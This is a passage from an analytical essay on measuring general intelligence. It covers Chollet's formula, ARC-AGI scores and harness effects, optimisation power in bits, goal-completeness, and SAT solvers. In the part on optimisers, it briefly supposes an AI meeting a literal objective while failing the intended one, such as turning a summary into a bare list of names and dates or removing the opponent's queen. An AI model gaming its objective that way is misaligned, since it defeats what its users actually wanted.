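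4. **Experience, E.** At each step of training, find how much information about the solution the new data offer that the system still lacks. Add up the steps and divide by the program's length.
5. **Generalisation difficulty, GD.** Take the shortest program that would have done best during training. GD is the share of the full solution that is still missing when someone has both this program and the system in its starting state.
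6. **Combination.** Divide GD by P + E. Average the result over the possible courses of training, counting any course that doesn't reach θ as 0. Multiply by the value and the skill, then average over the scope.

In symbols, with Pr(C) for the probability of a successful course of training C:

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar part, is high when a task's new cases require a lot that its training cases did not. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. In the training data, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. "True if the number is above zero" is a very short rule that fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because it keeps information that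 the shortest rule leaves out.

Suppose two systems learn a card game until each can win 80 per cent of its games, the level that counts as solving it. The shortest program that plays this well has 1,000 bits. Both systems start with 200 of them, perhaps because they already understand turns and suits, and the practice games contain the other 800. The fast learner absorbs each piece of information the first time it appears, while the slow learner needs to see it six times. Each repeat counts as experience because the slow learner still lacks the information, so its E rises to 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Assume GD is 0.5 and ω is 1. The third system in the table has never practised, because its programmer wrote the whole strategy into it.

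| System | Skill θ | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | θ × GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Built-in strategy | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill gives all three the same score, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is five times as intelligent as the slow one at this task. The third system scores zero because it has nothing left to work out. Block's machine would score about zero for the same reason, no matter how well it talked.

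The formula keeps the common form of task-based definitions but replaces performance with efficiency. Someone still has to choose the scope and the values. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective, and proposes human tasks as the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which carries over from running to swimming and climbing but is useless on the surface of Venus.

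As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the score depends on the choice of reference machine. A difference of a few hundred bits between machines would be large relative to the card game's 1,000 bits.

Priors raise a more basic difficulty. Chollet argues that a tester should subtract a system's knowledge about the world but not its built-in ways of learning, because these are the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. He concedes that the boundary is partly subjective, and that the brain's navigation system could fall on either side. But his formula measures P on the whole starting system, including the learning procedure, so a procedure well suited to a task can count against the system that has it.

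### Breadth without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take the opposite side and think researchers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs and stop looking for an intelligence that explains its performance. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for language models: generality (the aim of doing well on many tasks), stability (the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability) and realism (the assumption that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores). They keep generality and reject the other two.

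Their definition of generality is a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from an environment Q:

E(M) = expected value of f(t), where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1

If Q gives handball a probability of 0.5 and badminton and polo 0.25 each, a robot that scores 0.8 on handball, 0.6 on badminton and 0.4 on polo has a generality of 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65. This is again the common form, with the probabilities in Q as the weights. Block's machine would be perfectly general on any Q that its list covered, and it would meet the needs of a user whose tasks came from that Q.

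Dhar and colleagues use the same three sports in a thought experiment. One engineer trains a robot for all three. A second trains one only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. A third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds that no finite description of it can serve sports with conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim at breadth without making the other assumptions, but not that aiming at breadth works better. The first robot practised polo and the second didn't, so the comparison doesn't test how they would do at a sport neither had practised. Three numbers, one for each sport, would also be a finite description of all three abilities. Realism is interesting only if a few numbers account for scores on many tasks, and Shi and colleagues did find that most of the variation among their sixteen systems lay along one direction.

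The paper also reports that real models that do better on ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The models' rankings also differ on answering questions, extracting names from text and coding. This is a good reason not to choose an office assistant by its puzzle score. It's weaker evidence against using intelligence to explain performance, because general ability could still be one influence among several.

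Dhar and colleagues stress that by generality they mean observed performance, not generalisation in the sense of learning theory. Yet one of their main arguments for their proposal is a theorem from learning theory. It implies that using n tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about further tasks by a factor of about √n, so with 100 tasks the margin of error would be about a tenth as wide. The guarantee covers unseen tasks only if they come from the same environment Q, whereas Chollet worries about tasks that nobody had in mind when Q was chosen.

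### Learning as one more task

Someone who prefers scores can reply that learning is something a system does, so it can be scored too. "Learn a new card game" was on the list of six tasks at the start. A tester could explain nothing, allow ten practice rounds and score the eleventh. Every environment in Legg and Hutter's measure already works roughly like this. Chollet allows for this reply, saying that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is really a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

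This removes much of the contrast. A definition that includes enough learning tasks will rank Beth above Alice, and it can score faster learners higher by counting how many practice rounds they need.

Block's machine could still pass such a test, however. Its list contains whole conversations, so it can include one in which the judge teaches it a card game and it slowly improves. For any test of limited length, a long enough list can imitate a learner. In practice, such a list fails if the tasks are kept secret, because programmers can store answers only to games they can foresee, and covering every possible game would take more storage than exists. Success at a learning task is therefore good evidence of learning when neither the system nor its developers had encountered the task before. Chollet calls success under this stricter condition developer-aware generalisation.

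The other leftover is what happened before the test. Suppose one player has never seen a playing card and another has spent years on a game with nearly the same rules. If they make the same moves in all eleven rounds, any score calculated from those moves is the same for both. On Chollet's formula the first player gets the higher score, because the second brought more of the solution along. A tester can't fix this by adding more tasks, since the missing information is about the player's past. (Discounting modifications doesn't help either, since it covers only help that a system gets after the tester has fixed its starting state.)

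Whether this difference matters depends on what the score is used for. A casino that needs a dealer within days can ignore it, but it matters for predicting how either player would cope with an entirely different game.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is the most sustained attempt to test learning in this sense. Chollet published the first version with his 2019 paper, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests. The tasks avoid language and school knowledge. They are meant to require only what Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, takes to be innate in people: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The designers try to choose tasks on which extra knowledge doesn't help, instead of measuring each system's priors.

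The first two versions consist of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are harder. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to discover both by acting.

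The third version also scores efficiency. ARC Prize had roughly 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A system gets 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is demanding, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

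To keep developers from preparing for particular tasks, ARC Prize publishes some and holds others back. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, and the companies agree not to keep any of the data. These tasks still pass through the companies' computers, so ARC Prize admits that some may leak over time. It plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

Scores on the first two versions rose quickly. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025*, the competition's technical report (2026), attributes much of that year's progress to programs that repeatedly refine a candidate solution to each puzzle using feedback. Some of the competitive systems were networks with only 7 million parameters and no prior training, which suggests that solving such puzzles doesn't require vast knowledge.

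By July 2026 one commercial model had scored close to the maximum on both grid tests, but much lower on the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. On the games in ARC-AGI-3 it scored 30.2 per cent, at a slightly lower setting for reasoning effort. That was still the best result on the games at the time, and the best model in March had scored only about 0.5 per cent.

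### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for long conversations, preserving the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condensing the record when it grows too long.

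| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when the setting is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is its 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness.

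OpenAI had found the same effect in July. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

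Astra's scores with the Standard harness and with the adapter both measure the model together with a memory, and the adapter has the better memory. A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change during a game, so whatever Astra learns about a game has to be in the notes or reasoning that the harness passes on. In Chollet's terms, an intelligent system updates its state after each piece of feedback. Here the harness holds that state, so the model couldn't learn a game without one.

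Comparing models with people doesn't settle which memory setup is fair, because human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter but did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it compares companies' models under equal conditions and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The first reason is sound for ranking models, but the second is less convincing, because a person who after each move forgot every thought they hadn't written down would also play badly.

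Some harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report a score of 99 per cent on the public games with unchanged models from Anthropic, though ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. The researchers designed this procedure with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, so they deserve part of the credit for finding the rules. It is more reasonable to count the adapter as part of the learner, because OpenAI built the adapter's features for long conversations in general and they contain nothing about these games.

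If the adapter is part of the system, the result is strong evidence that the system learns efficiently within a game. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines began to finish the games.

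Actions measure only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. They stand in for E, the experience gained during the test, but leave out P, which for Astra includes everything it learned in training before the first move. Systems can get nearly equal scores with very different prior information, as runs that the software company Agno reports in *ARC-AGI-Arcade* show. In Agno's set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had to discover the rules without a manual and scored 96.2 per cent on the public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 after receiving manuals based on GPT-5.6's play. These are a vendor's figures on public games, and nobody could have given Astra such manuals for the hidden ones. Its training may still have included the public games or similar ones, and a count of actions can't show how much that helped.

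ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. Learning to run a restaurant has none of these features, and the results a person learns from can take months to appear.

The newest results come from the 2026 competition, which ARC Prize decided in December. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a system by Yi-Chia Chen and the Austrian Fields Model Initiative solved 91.25 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles using open-source AI and no internet connection. Four teams passed the 85 per cent mark for the grand prize, which nobody had won before. The systems hadn't seen the test puzzles, but the teams had been able to study published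 examples in the same format for more than a year. Whatever they built into their programs from that study counts as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition.

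## How wide task performance relates to general optimisation

Every task includes a rule for scoring outcomes, which sets an objective. A system that does well on many tasks therefore seems able to reach many objectives. An optimiser is a system that finds or brings about outcomes ranking high on some objective, and a general optimiser does this efficiently for a wide range of objectives in a wide range of domains. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as this ability, which he calls "efficient cross-domain optimization". Keenan (2008) illustrates the definition with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A person who watches a beaver can work out how to build a dam.

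Defining general intelligence as general optimisation is different from defining it by the tasks a system can solve, though the two are so close that people easily confuse them. Being a general optimiser is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a test that covers a wide range of tasks.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation by how small a target a system hits:

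1. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached.
3. Divide this number by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign.

Optimisation power = −log2(outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimisation power is −log2(2/8) = 2 bits. An outcome in the best 1/1024 is worth 10 bits, and one in the best millionth is worth about 20.

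A test of ten true-or-false questions shows how bits differ from ordinary scores. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the answer sheet.

| Correct answers | Score | Answer sheets at least as good | Optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 638 | 0.7 |

The tenth correct answer adds 0.1 to the score but 3.5 bits to the optimisation power, because full marks are much rarer than nine out of ten. A score of 0.5 corresponds to less than one bit of optimisation power, since more than half of all answer sheets do at least as well.

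Simple counting assumes that all outcomes would be equally likely without the system. Suppose a heater brings a room to the second best of eight possible temperatures. Counting gives 2 bits. But if mild weather would have produced one of the two best temperatures nine times in ten without the heater, the heater's score should be only −log2(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accounts for this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action.

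The number of bits alone is not a measure of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out, in reply to Yudkowsky's post, that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in a single domain.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another problem in the discussion of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008). He compared two programs that each output ten million bits. The first must output all zeros or all ones. Only those two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second must output an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although composing a song seems to take far more intelligence than printing zeros.

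Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. He said it would be the harder of the two for someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed. He is right about the random searcher, but this means that bits measure how rare good outcomes are. Rarity is a poor guide to how hard those outcomes are to find for a system that can use the problem's structure.

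### Why efficiency matters

Someone who could keep handing in the true-or-false test would eventually get full marks by guessing, after 1,024 attempts on average. In the same way, random search will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers, as long as it can recognise a solution, so it would be a general optimiser if efficiency didn't matter.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum essay, compares random search with binary search. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, binary search looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. This takes about 20 steps, while checking entries in a random order takes about half a million on average. But binary search doesn't work on an unsorted list. It is efficient because it relies on a structure that only some problems have, so requiring a system to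 be efficient can conflict with requiring it to solve a wide range of problems.

Yudkowsky at first proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but soon admitted that this was "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio, yet he thinks the second is probably much better designed. In a random search, each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many, whereas the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

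Different resources are also hard to add up. If a system would give up one unit of memory for two units of processing, memory may be twice as valuable, or the system may use processing badly. Hanson wanted to use the economics of production, which measures how output changes as inputs change. Economists can compare different inputs by their market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to set those prices, and a society's foolish investors will set them badly.

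He suggested that researchers might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Human engineers would rank above natural selection, which took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10^44 experiments to produce today's organisms. He argues that engineers would produce far better designs with the same time and number of trials. But a partial ordering leaves many pairs unranked, such as a system that does better when time is short and one that does better when memory is short.

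Yudkowsky set out the definition in a 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. A later summary of the post mentions that one could also divide by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. This is close to how Chollet treats priors, and it matters for a machine like Deep Blue. Its programmers' work was done once but improved its play in every game. A chess result therefore reflects both the programmers' search for a good program and the program's search for a good move.

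### When a general optimiser does badly

A general optimiser does well on a task only if someone can give it the task's objective and it has the means to achieve it. Yudkowsky's measure uses the system's own ranking of outcomes, while a test uses the tester's. A brilliant lawyer who is bored by card games and plays them carelessly will score poorly, but the score is weak evidence of how well the lawyer can get what they want.

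Some objectives are also hard to state. A programmer can define a win at chess exactly, but nobody has a rule that separates every good summary of a letter from the bad ones. If the programmer asks for the shortest text that contains every name and date in the letter, a powerful optimiser will return a list of names and dates. That list fully achieves the stated objective, but a person grading it as a summary would fail it.

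A system can also achieve the intended result by a method that the test doesn't allow. Yudkowsky wants his definition to count creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard. He notes that nothing prevents this outside a tournament. A chess test gives no credit for such a move, so it measures optimisation within the rules but not all of the wider ability he has in mind.

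Even with the right objective, a system needs suitable conditions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a language model on a server in the desert with no power source can do nothing, and that people can't carry out most of their plans in the deep sea or interstellar space. The outcome also has to depend on what the system does. One reader of Yudkowsky's post arranged games on a spectrum from fair roulette, which intelligence can't influence, through blackjack, where skill helps slightly, to chess and Go. Including roulette in a task set would not help distinguish a superhuman optimiser from a random one.

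### Goal-completeness

Shapira (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, calls an AI goal-complete if it accepts an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future toward that goal. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, this one requires that somebody else can supply the goal.

The term "goal-complete" comes from an analogy with Turing-completeness in computing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that carries out one fixed program. A universal Turing machine, like the reference machines in Legg and Hutter's measure, can imitate any other Turing machine, and a system that can do this is called Turing-complete. Similarly, a goal-complete AI would be able to pursue the goal of any other AI.

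Shapira uses the analogy to predict how AI will develop. Early video games such as Breakout (1976) ran on circuits built for a single game. Manufacturers later replaced these with general-purpose chips and put the rules of each game into software. Microwave ovens and even electric toothbrushes now work the same way, because they also need to process information. Shapira expects AI to converge similarly on a "goal engine" with separate steering code, since he sees most tools as clumsy ways of steering the future towards outcomes that people want. He called GPT-4 the furthest step so far, because people could describe a wide range of outcomes to it in ordinary language.

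One critic objected that the no-free-lunch theorem prevents goal-completeness from being a rigorous concept. The critic argued that most possible goals specify a location for every atom in the universe, and that acting at random works as well as trying when averaged over all such goals. Shapira replied that most Turing machines are just as useless, since they print enormous, nearly random strings that no real computer could produce, yet nobody rejects Turing-completeness for that reason.

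The theorem doesn't quite fit this case, because it applies to searchers who learn how good an option is only by trying it, while a goal-complete system receives a description of its goal. In the earlier two-box example, a searcher who knows that only the right-hand box contains a "yes" will open that box first. The critic is right that nearly all arrangements of atoms are out of reach, so planning and random action would both fail at nearly every goal. Goal-completeness is therefore useful only as a claim about goals that someone can describe and a system could feasibly reach.

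The same critic asked whether a machine that acts at random forever is goal-complete, since it will eventually reach any goal state by chance. Shapira accepted that this is a degenerate case, and that goal-completeness requires a reasonable amount of optimisation power as well as a wide range of goals. The word "effectively" in his definition therefore serves the same purpose as "efficient" in Yudkowsky's, and is just as hard to make precise.

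The analogy with computing is weakest for how well a system reaches its goal. A universal machine produces exactly the same output as the machine it imitates, however slowly, so a computer scientist can prove that a system is Turing-complete. But a system that adopts another system's goal may not be as good at reaching it, often because it is too slow. A person can adopt Deep Blue's goal of winning at chess and still play worse. The person could work out Deep Blue's moves by following its program with pencil and paper, but would run out of time in any real game.

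Shapira claims that people are goal-complete and other animals are not, because people can represent any goal in a large domain and often think of useful steps towards it. Another commenter found the distinction fuzzy and asked what a human who was not goal-complete would look like. Shapira answered in terms of a "large fraction" of cases and "appreciable" progress. This suggests that goal-completeness is a matter of degree, unlike universality, which a machine either has or lacks.

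A computer engineer disputed the prediction that AI will converge on goal engines. General-purpose chips spread because their components are cheap and extremely reliable, so an oven works well on a chip with far more functions than it needs. AI systems are much less reliable, and the engineer expected companies to put narrow, restricted ones in charge of anything important. As an example of such caution, the engineer described a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse in case the chip failed to switch off the heating element. Shapira expected a goal-complete system to be at least as reliable as a narrow one, but agreed that specialised designs sometimes save money, as with Bitcoin-mining chips. Shapira's history of electronics is evidence that general designs can win, but their success depended on costs and failure rates that may be different for AI.

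### One procedure or many skills

Good scores on a wide range of tasks can come from very different mechanisms. A system may apply a single search procedure to every task. It may contain many separate skills, like MIRI's Kludge AI or, at the extreme, Block's machine with its stored conversations. Or it may have a procedure that builds a new skill for each new kind of task.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out two hypotheses about which mechanisms could work in the real world:

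- **The compact hypothesis.** Some algorithms that are not collections of narrow optimisers can optimise efficiently across all the domains that matter in practice. They don't have to work in every domain a mathematician could define.
- **The ensemble hypothesis.** Algorithms of this sort don't exist, or they are either very inefficient or not general enough. A general optimiser has to select, build and combine narrow optimisers, some of which may serve several domains.

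"Compact" here describes how an optimiser works, not how long its program is. The essay does not count AIXI as compact, even though a short formula defines it.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that all general intelligence follows one underlying principle. It grants that human cognition looks complex and messy, but offers Turing-completeness as a precedent, since any set of rules for manipulating data is universal if it meets a certain requirement. This makes a single principle easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that a single efficient procedure exists, because a universal computer can run an ensemble of a thousand narrow programs as easily as one general program.

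*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes what a world without general intelligence might look like. In its example, social, spatial and scientific intelligence are separate, and each is scored from 0 to 100. A system with the profile (0, 42, 98) would have no social ability, moderate spatial ability and great scientific ability. Each profile also has a level of effort, which measures how hard it is to build, and a level of power. If every improvement in one ability required its own effort, developers could still build a system with the profile (98, 98, 98). It would do well on a wide test, but only because they had worked on each ability separately.

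### Evidence from the brain

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that the human brain is an ensemble. Its main evidence is from vision. Damage to one region of an adult's visual cortex can leave the person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. In a much rarer condition, people have trouble with objects but not with faces. If one general procedure recognised everything, damage to it should affect both abilities.

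Face recognition also becomes more specialised during infancy. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they distinguish human faces better. In studies of white infants, three-month-olds recognised faces from all four racial groups tested, six-month-olds recognised only white and Chinese faces, and nine-month-olds recognised only white ones. The essay presents these findings as strong evidence against fully general perception.

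The evidence from infants is weaker than the essay suggests. A general learning procedure that sees mostly one kind of face would probably also become best at that kind, so the narrowing shows that the finished skill is specialised, but not whether the learning procedure is. The essay itself reports evidence of a flexible procedure. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille or hearing words.

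The essay adds that people who practise chess, typing or a musical instrument may develop circuits dedicated to that skill. It concludes that humans have some general machinery for planning, abstraction and learning, but become good at a task by building a special circuit for it, which would make our general optimiser a procedure for making narrow ones.

One commenter replied that the essay's two hypotheses cover three possibilities, because a fixed set of skills is very different from an ability to build new ones. The commenter thought humans were partly like both, since we can learn new tasks but find it harder the further they are from what we can already do. The essay's author answered that they had mostly used "ensemble" to mean a system that builds skills, and hadn't considered a fixed set as a model of general intelligence. With that meaning, the ensemble hypothesis differs much less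 from the compact one, because a single efficient procedure that can learn chess, medicine and carpentry is in an important sense a general optimiser, even if it produces a separate skill for each.

According to the essay, human brains may also be a poor guide to what is possible, because evolution may have started with an ensemble and then had no workable path to a compact design. The essay still treats the brain as some evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, because an ensemble brain would be more likely if compact optimisers didn't exist.

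### Transfer between domains

The hypotheses imply different results when a system improves in one domain. If one procedure makes all the predictions, improving it should improve predictions in every domain. But better weather forecasting need not help with forecasting prices if each domain has its own predictor. The table separates the two kinds of ensemble.

| Mechanism | Effect of an improvement in one domain | Result on an unfamiliar kind of task |
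|---|---|---|
| One procedure for every task | Other domains improve too, if the procedure itself has improved | The procedure works without a new skill |
| A fixed set of skills | Other domains hardly change | The system fails unless an existing skill happens to fit |
| A procedure that builds skills | A better skill helps only in its domain, while a better builder speeds up later learning | The system does badly at first and improves with practice |

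A researcher could test these predictions by training a system in one domain and measuring its performance and speed of learning in another. But the commenter who distinguished the three mechanisms pointed out that part of learning chess is learning particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help in Go even if a system uses one procedure for both. A lack of transfer may therefore mean only that what the system learned was specific to the first domain. Another commenter said that people who practise one thing don't usually get better at unrelated things, but this could be true whether people have a fixed set of skills or a procedure that builds new ones.

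According to the essay, AI would progress much faster under the compact hypothesis, because an advance in one domain would spread to the others. Under the ensemble hypothesis, developers would have to work on each domain separately and might see diminishing returns in each. A commenter asked why an AI that can run many copies in parallel couldn't learn every domain. The essay doesn't rule this out, and such an AI would handle as wide a range of tasks as a compact optimiser, but it would need more resources.

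The essay also connects the hypotheses to the no-free-lunch theorem. It suggests that the more regularity the world has, the more a single algorithm can exploit, so the brain's ensemble structure may be a sign that the world's regularity is limited. The commenter doubted this and imagined searching for high ground in two landscapes. One is a broad hill covered in many random bumps. The bumps leave little to exploit, yet the best strategy is a simple one that models the hill. The other is a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. It offers large gains, but a searcher has to find each spike and deal with it separately. A collection of special methods may therefore work best even in a world with plenty of structure to exploit.

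### What a score does not reveal

A set of scores can't show which of these mechanisms produced it, and neither can optimisation power, which is calculated from the outcome. A program that searches for the best move and one that looks it up get the same number of bits for the same result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of general intelligence, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on how many kinds of goal a system can reach in how many kinds of surroundings. They deny that this has to be a unified capacity, so a system with a collection of separate skills can also be generally intelligent. The difference does affect what a tester can infer about the next task, since a collection of separate skills may not include the one required. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify assumptions about others.

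The scores also don't show whether the system has a goal of its own. In Yudkowsky's account of inferring goals from results, a goal is a good explanation only if it makes the total description of events shorter. Suppose 30 tosses of a coin give a random-looking sequence. Someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would make the result count as 30 bits of optimisation. But describing that goal means writing out the whole sequence, so the claim takes as much information to state as it explains. Even when a goal does shorten the description, a simpler explanation may be available. For example, an observer can say that a coin always lands heads without adding that it wants to.

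Yudkowsky considers talk of goals most useful when an observer can predict the final outcome but not the steps, even after someone disturbs the system. If roadworks block a driver's usual route to the airport, a friend may not know which way the driver will go but can still expect them to arrive. Ordinary tests seldom provide such evidence about a system's own goals, because the tester supplies the objective and the task ends when the tester has a score. A chess program that a user can set to play either to win or to lose optimises well in both cases without favouring either result.

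Two students can also get the same marks for different reasons. One may enjoy mathematics, while the other only wants a place at medical school, and the difference would appear only after the exams, when each could choose what to do next. Similarly, a system with high scores on every task might have no aim beyond the current task, or it might do the tasks as a means to something else. To find out, a researcher would have to examine its internal workings or observe what it does when no one has given it an objective. A total score also doesn't show whether the system only returns answers or also acts on its surroundings, which depends on how people have built and connected it.

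## Harmless tools that count as optimisers

Many ordinary programs, such as SAT solvers, can solve a huge variety of optimisation problems, and nobody fears them. If general intelligence is the ability to optimise efficiently for many objectives in many domains, some of these programs seem to have a lot of it. According to the harmless-tool objection, a definition with this result fails to capture what people mean by general intelligence, or at least what makes them wary of it.

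### A shift schedule as a formula

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is usually made up of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", such as "Ana works the morning or Ben works the morning", and is true if at least one of the statements is true. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a setting of the variables that makes the formula true, and the standard kind can also prove that none exists.

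Suppose a manager has to assign Ana, Ben and Cleo to a morning, an evening and a night shift. There are nine variables, one for each combination of person and shift. The manager's requirements become 15 clauses:

| Requirement | Example of a clause | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone works every shift | Ana works the night, or Ben does, or Cleo does | 3 |
| Nobody works two shifts | Ana doesn't work the morning, or Ana doesn't work the evening | 9 |
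| Ana can't work nights, and Ben can't work mornings or nights | Ana doesn't work the night | 3 |

Nine variables have 2^9 = 512 possible settings, and only one of them makes all 15 clauses true. The solver can find it by deduction. Neither Ana nor Ben works the night, so Cleo must. Cleo then can't work the morning, and neither can Ben, so Ana takes the morning and Ben the evening. In larger formulas, deduction alone doesn't settle every variable. The solver then guesses a value, follows the consequences, and undoes the guess if it leads to a contradiction.

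Joar Skalse used SAT solvers as an example of optimisers in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). One reader asked what such a program optimises, since it has no obvious quantity to maximise. The reply was that many solvers try to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The objective here is the number of true clauses, which can't exceed 15. Finding the one perfect setting out of 512 counts as 9 bits of optimisation power.

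The same program can do far more than plan shifts. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the solution may be much harder. For example, anyone can check that a route visits 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but there are far too many routes to try them all. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into SAT. The translation works roughly as follows:

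1. Take a program that checks proposed solutions to the problem.
2. Create variables for the contents of the computer's memory at every step of the check.
3. Add clauses that fix the starting memory, except for the part that holds the proposed solution.
4. Add clauses that allow each step to follow from the one before only as the program's rules permit.
5. Add a clause that is true only if the program ends by accepting the solution.

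Any setting of the variables that makes this formula true describes a successful check, so it contains a solution. Planning routes, drawing up timetables, packing items and searching for a formal proof of limited length all fit this pattern.

Translating a hard problem into a SAT formula doesn't make it easy. Matching a secure hash can be written as a SAT formula too, but is still impractical. Nobody knows a method that solves every SAT formula quickly, but many formulas from real work have structure that solvers can use. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, notes that companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables for fleets of cars and data centres. Security researchers use SAT solvers to model large bodies of code, either to verify that the code is safe or to find its weak points.

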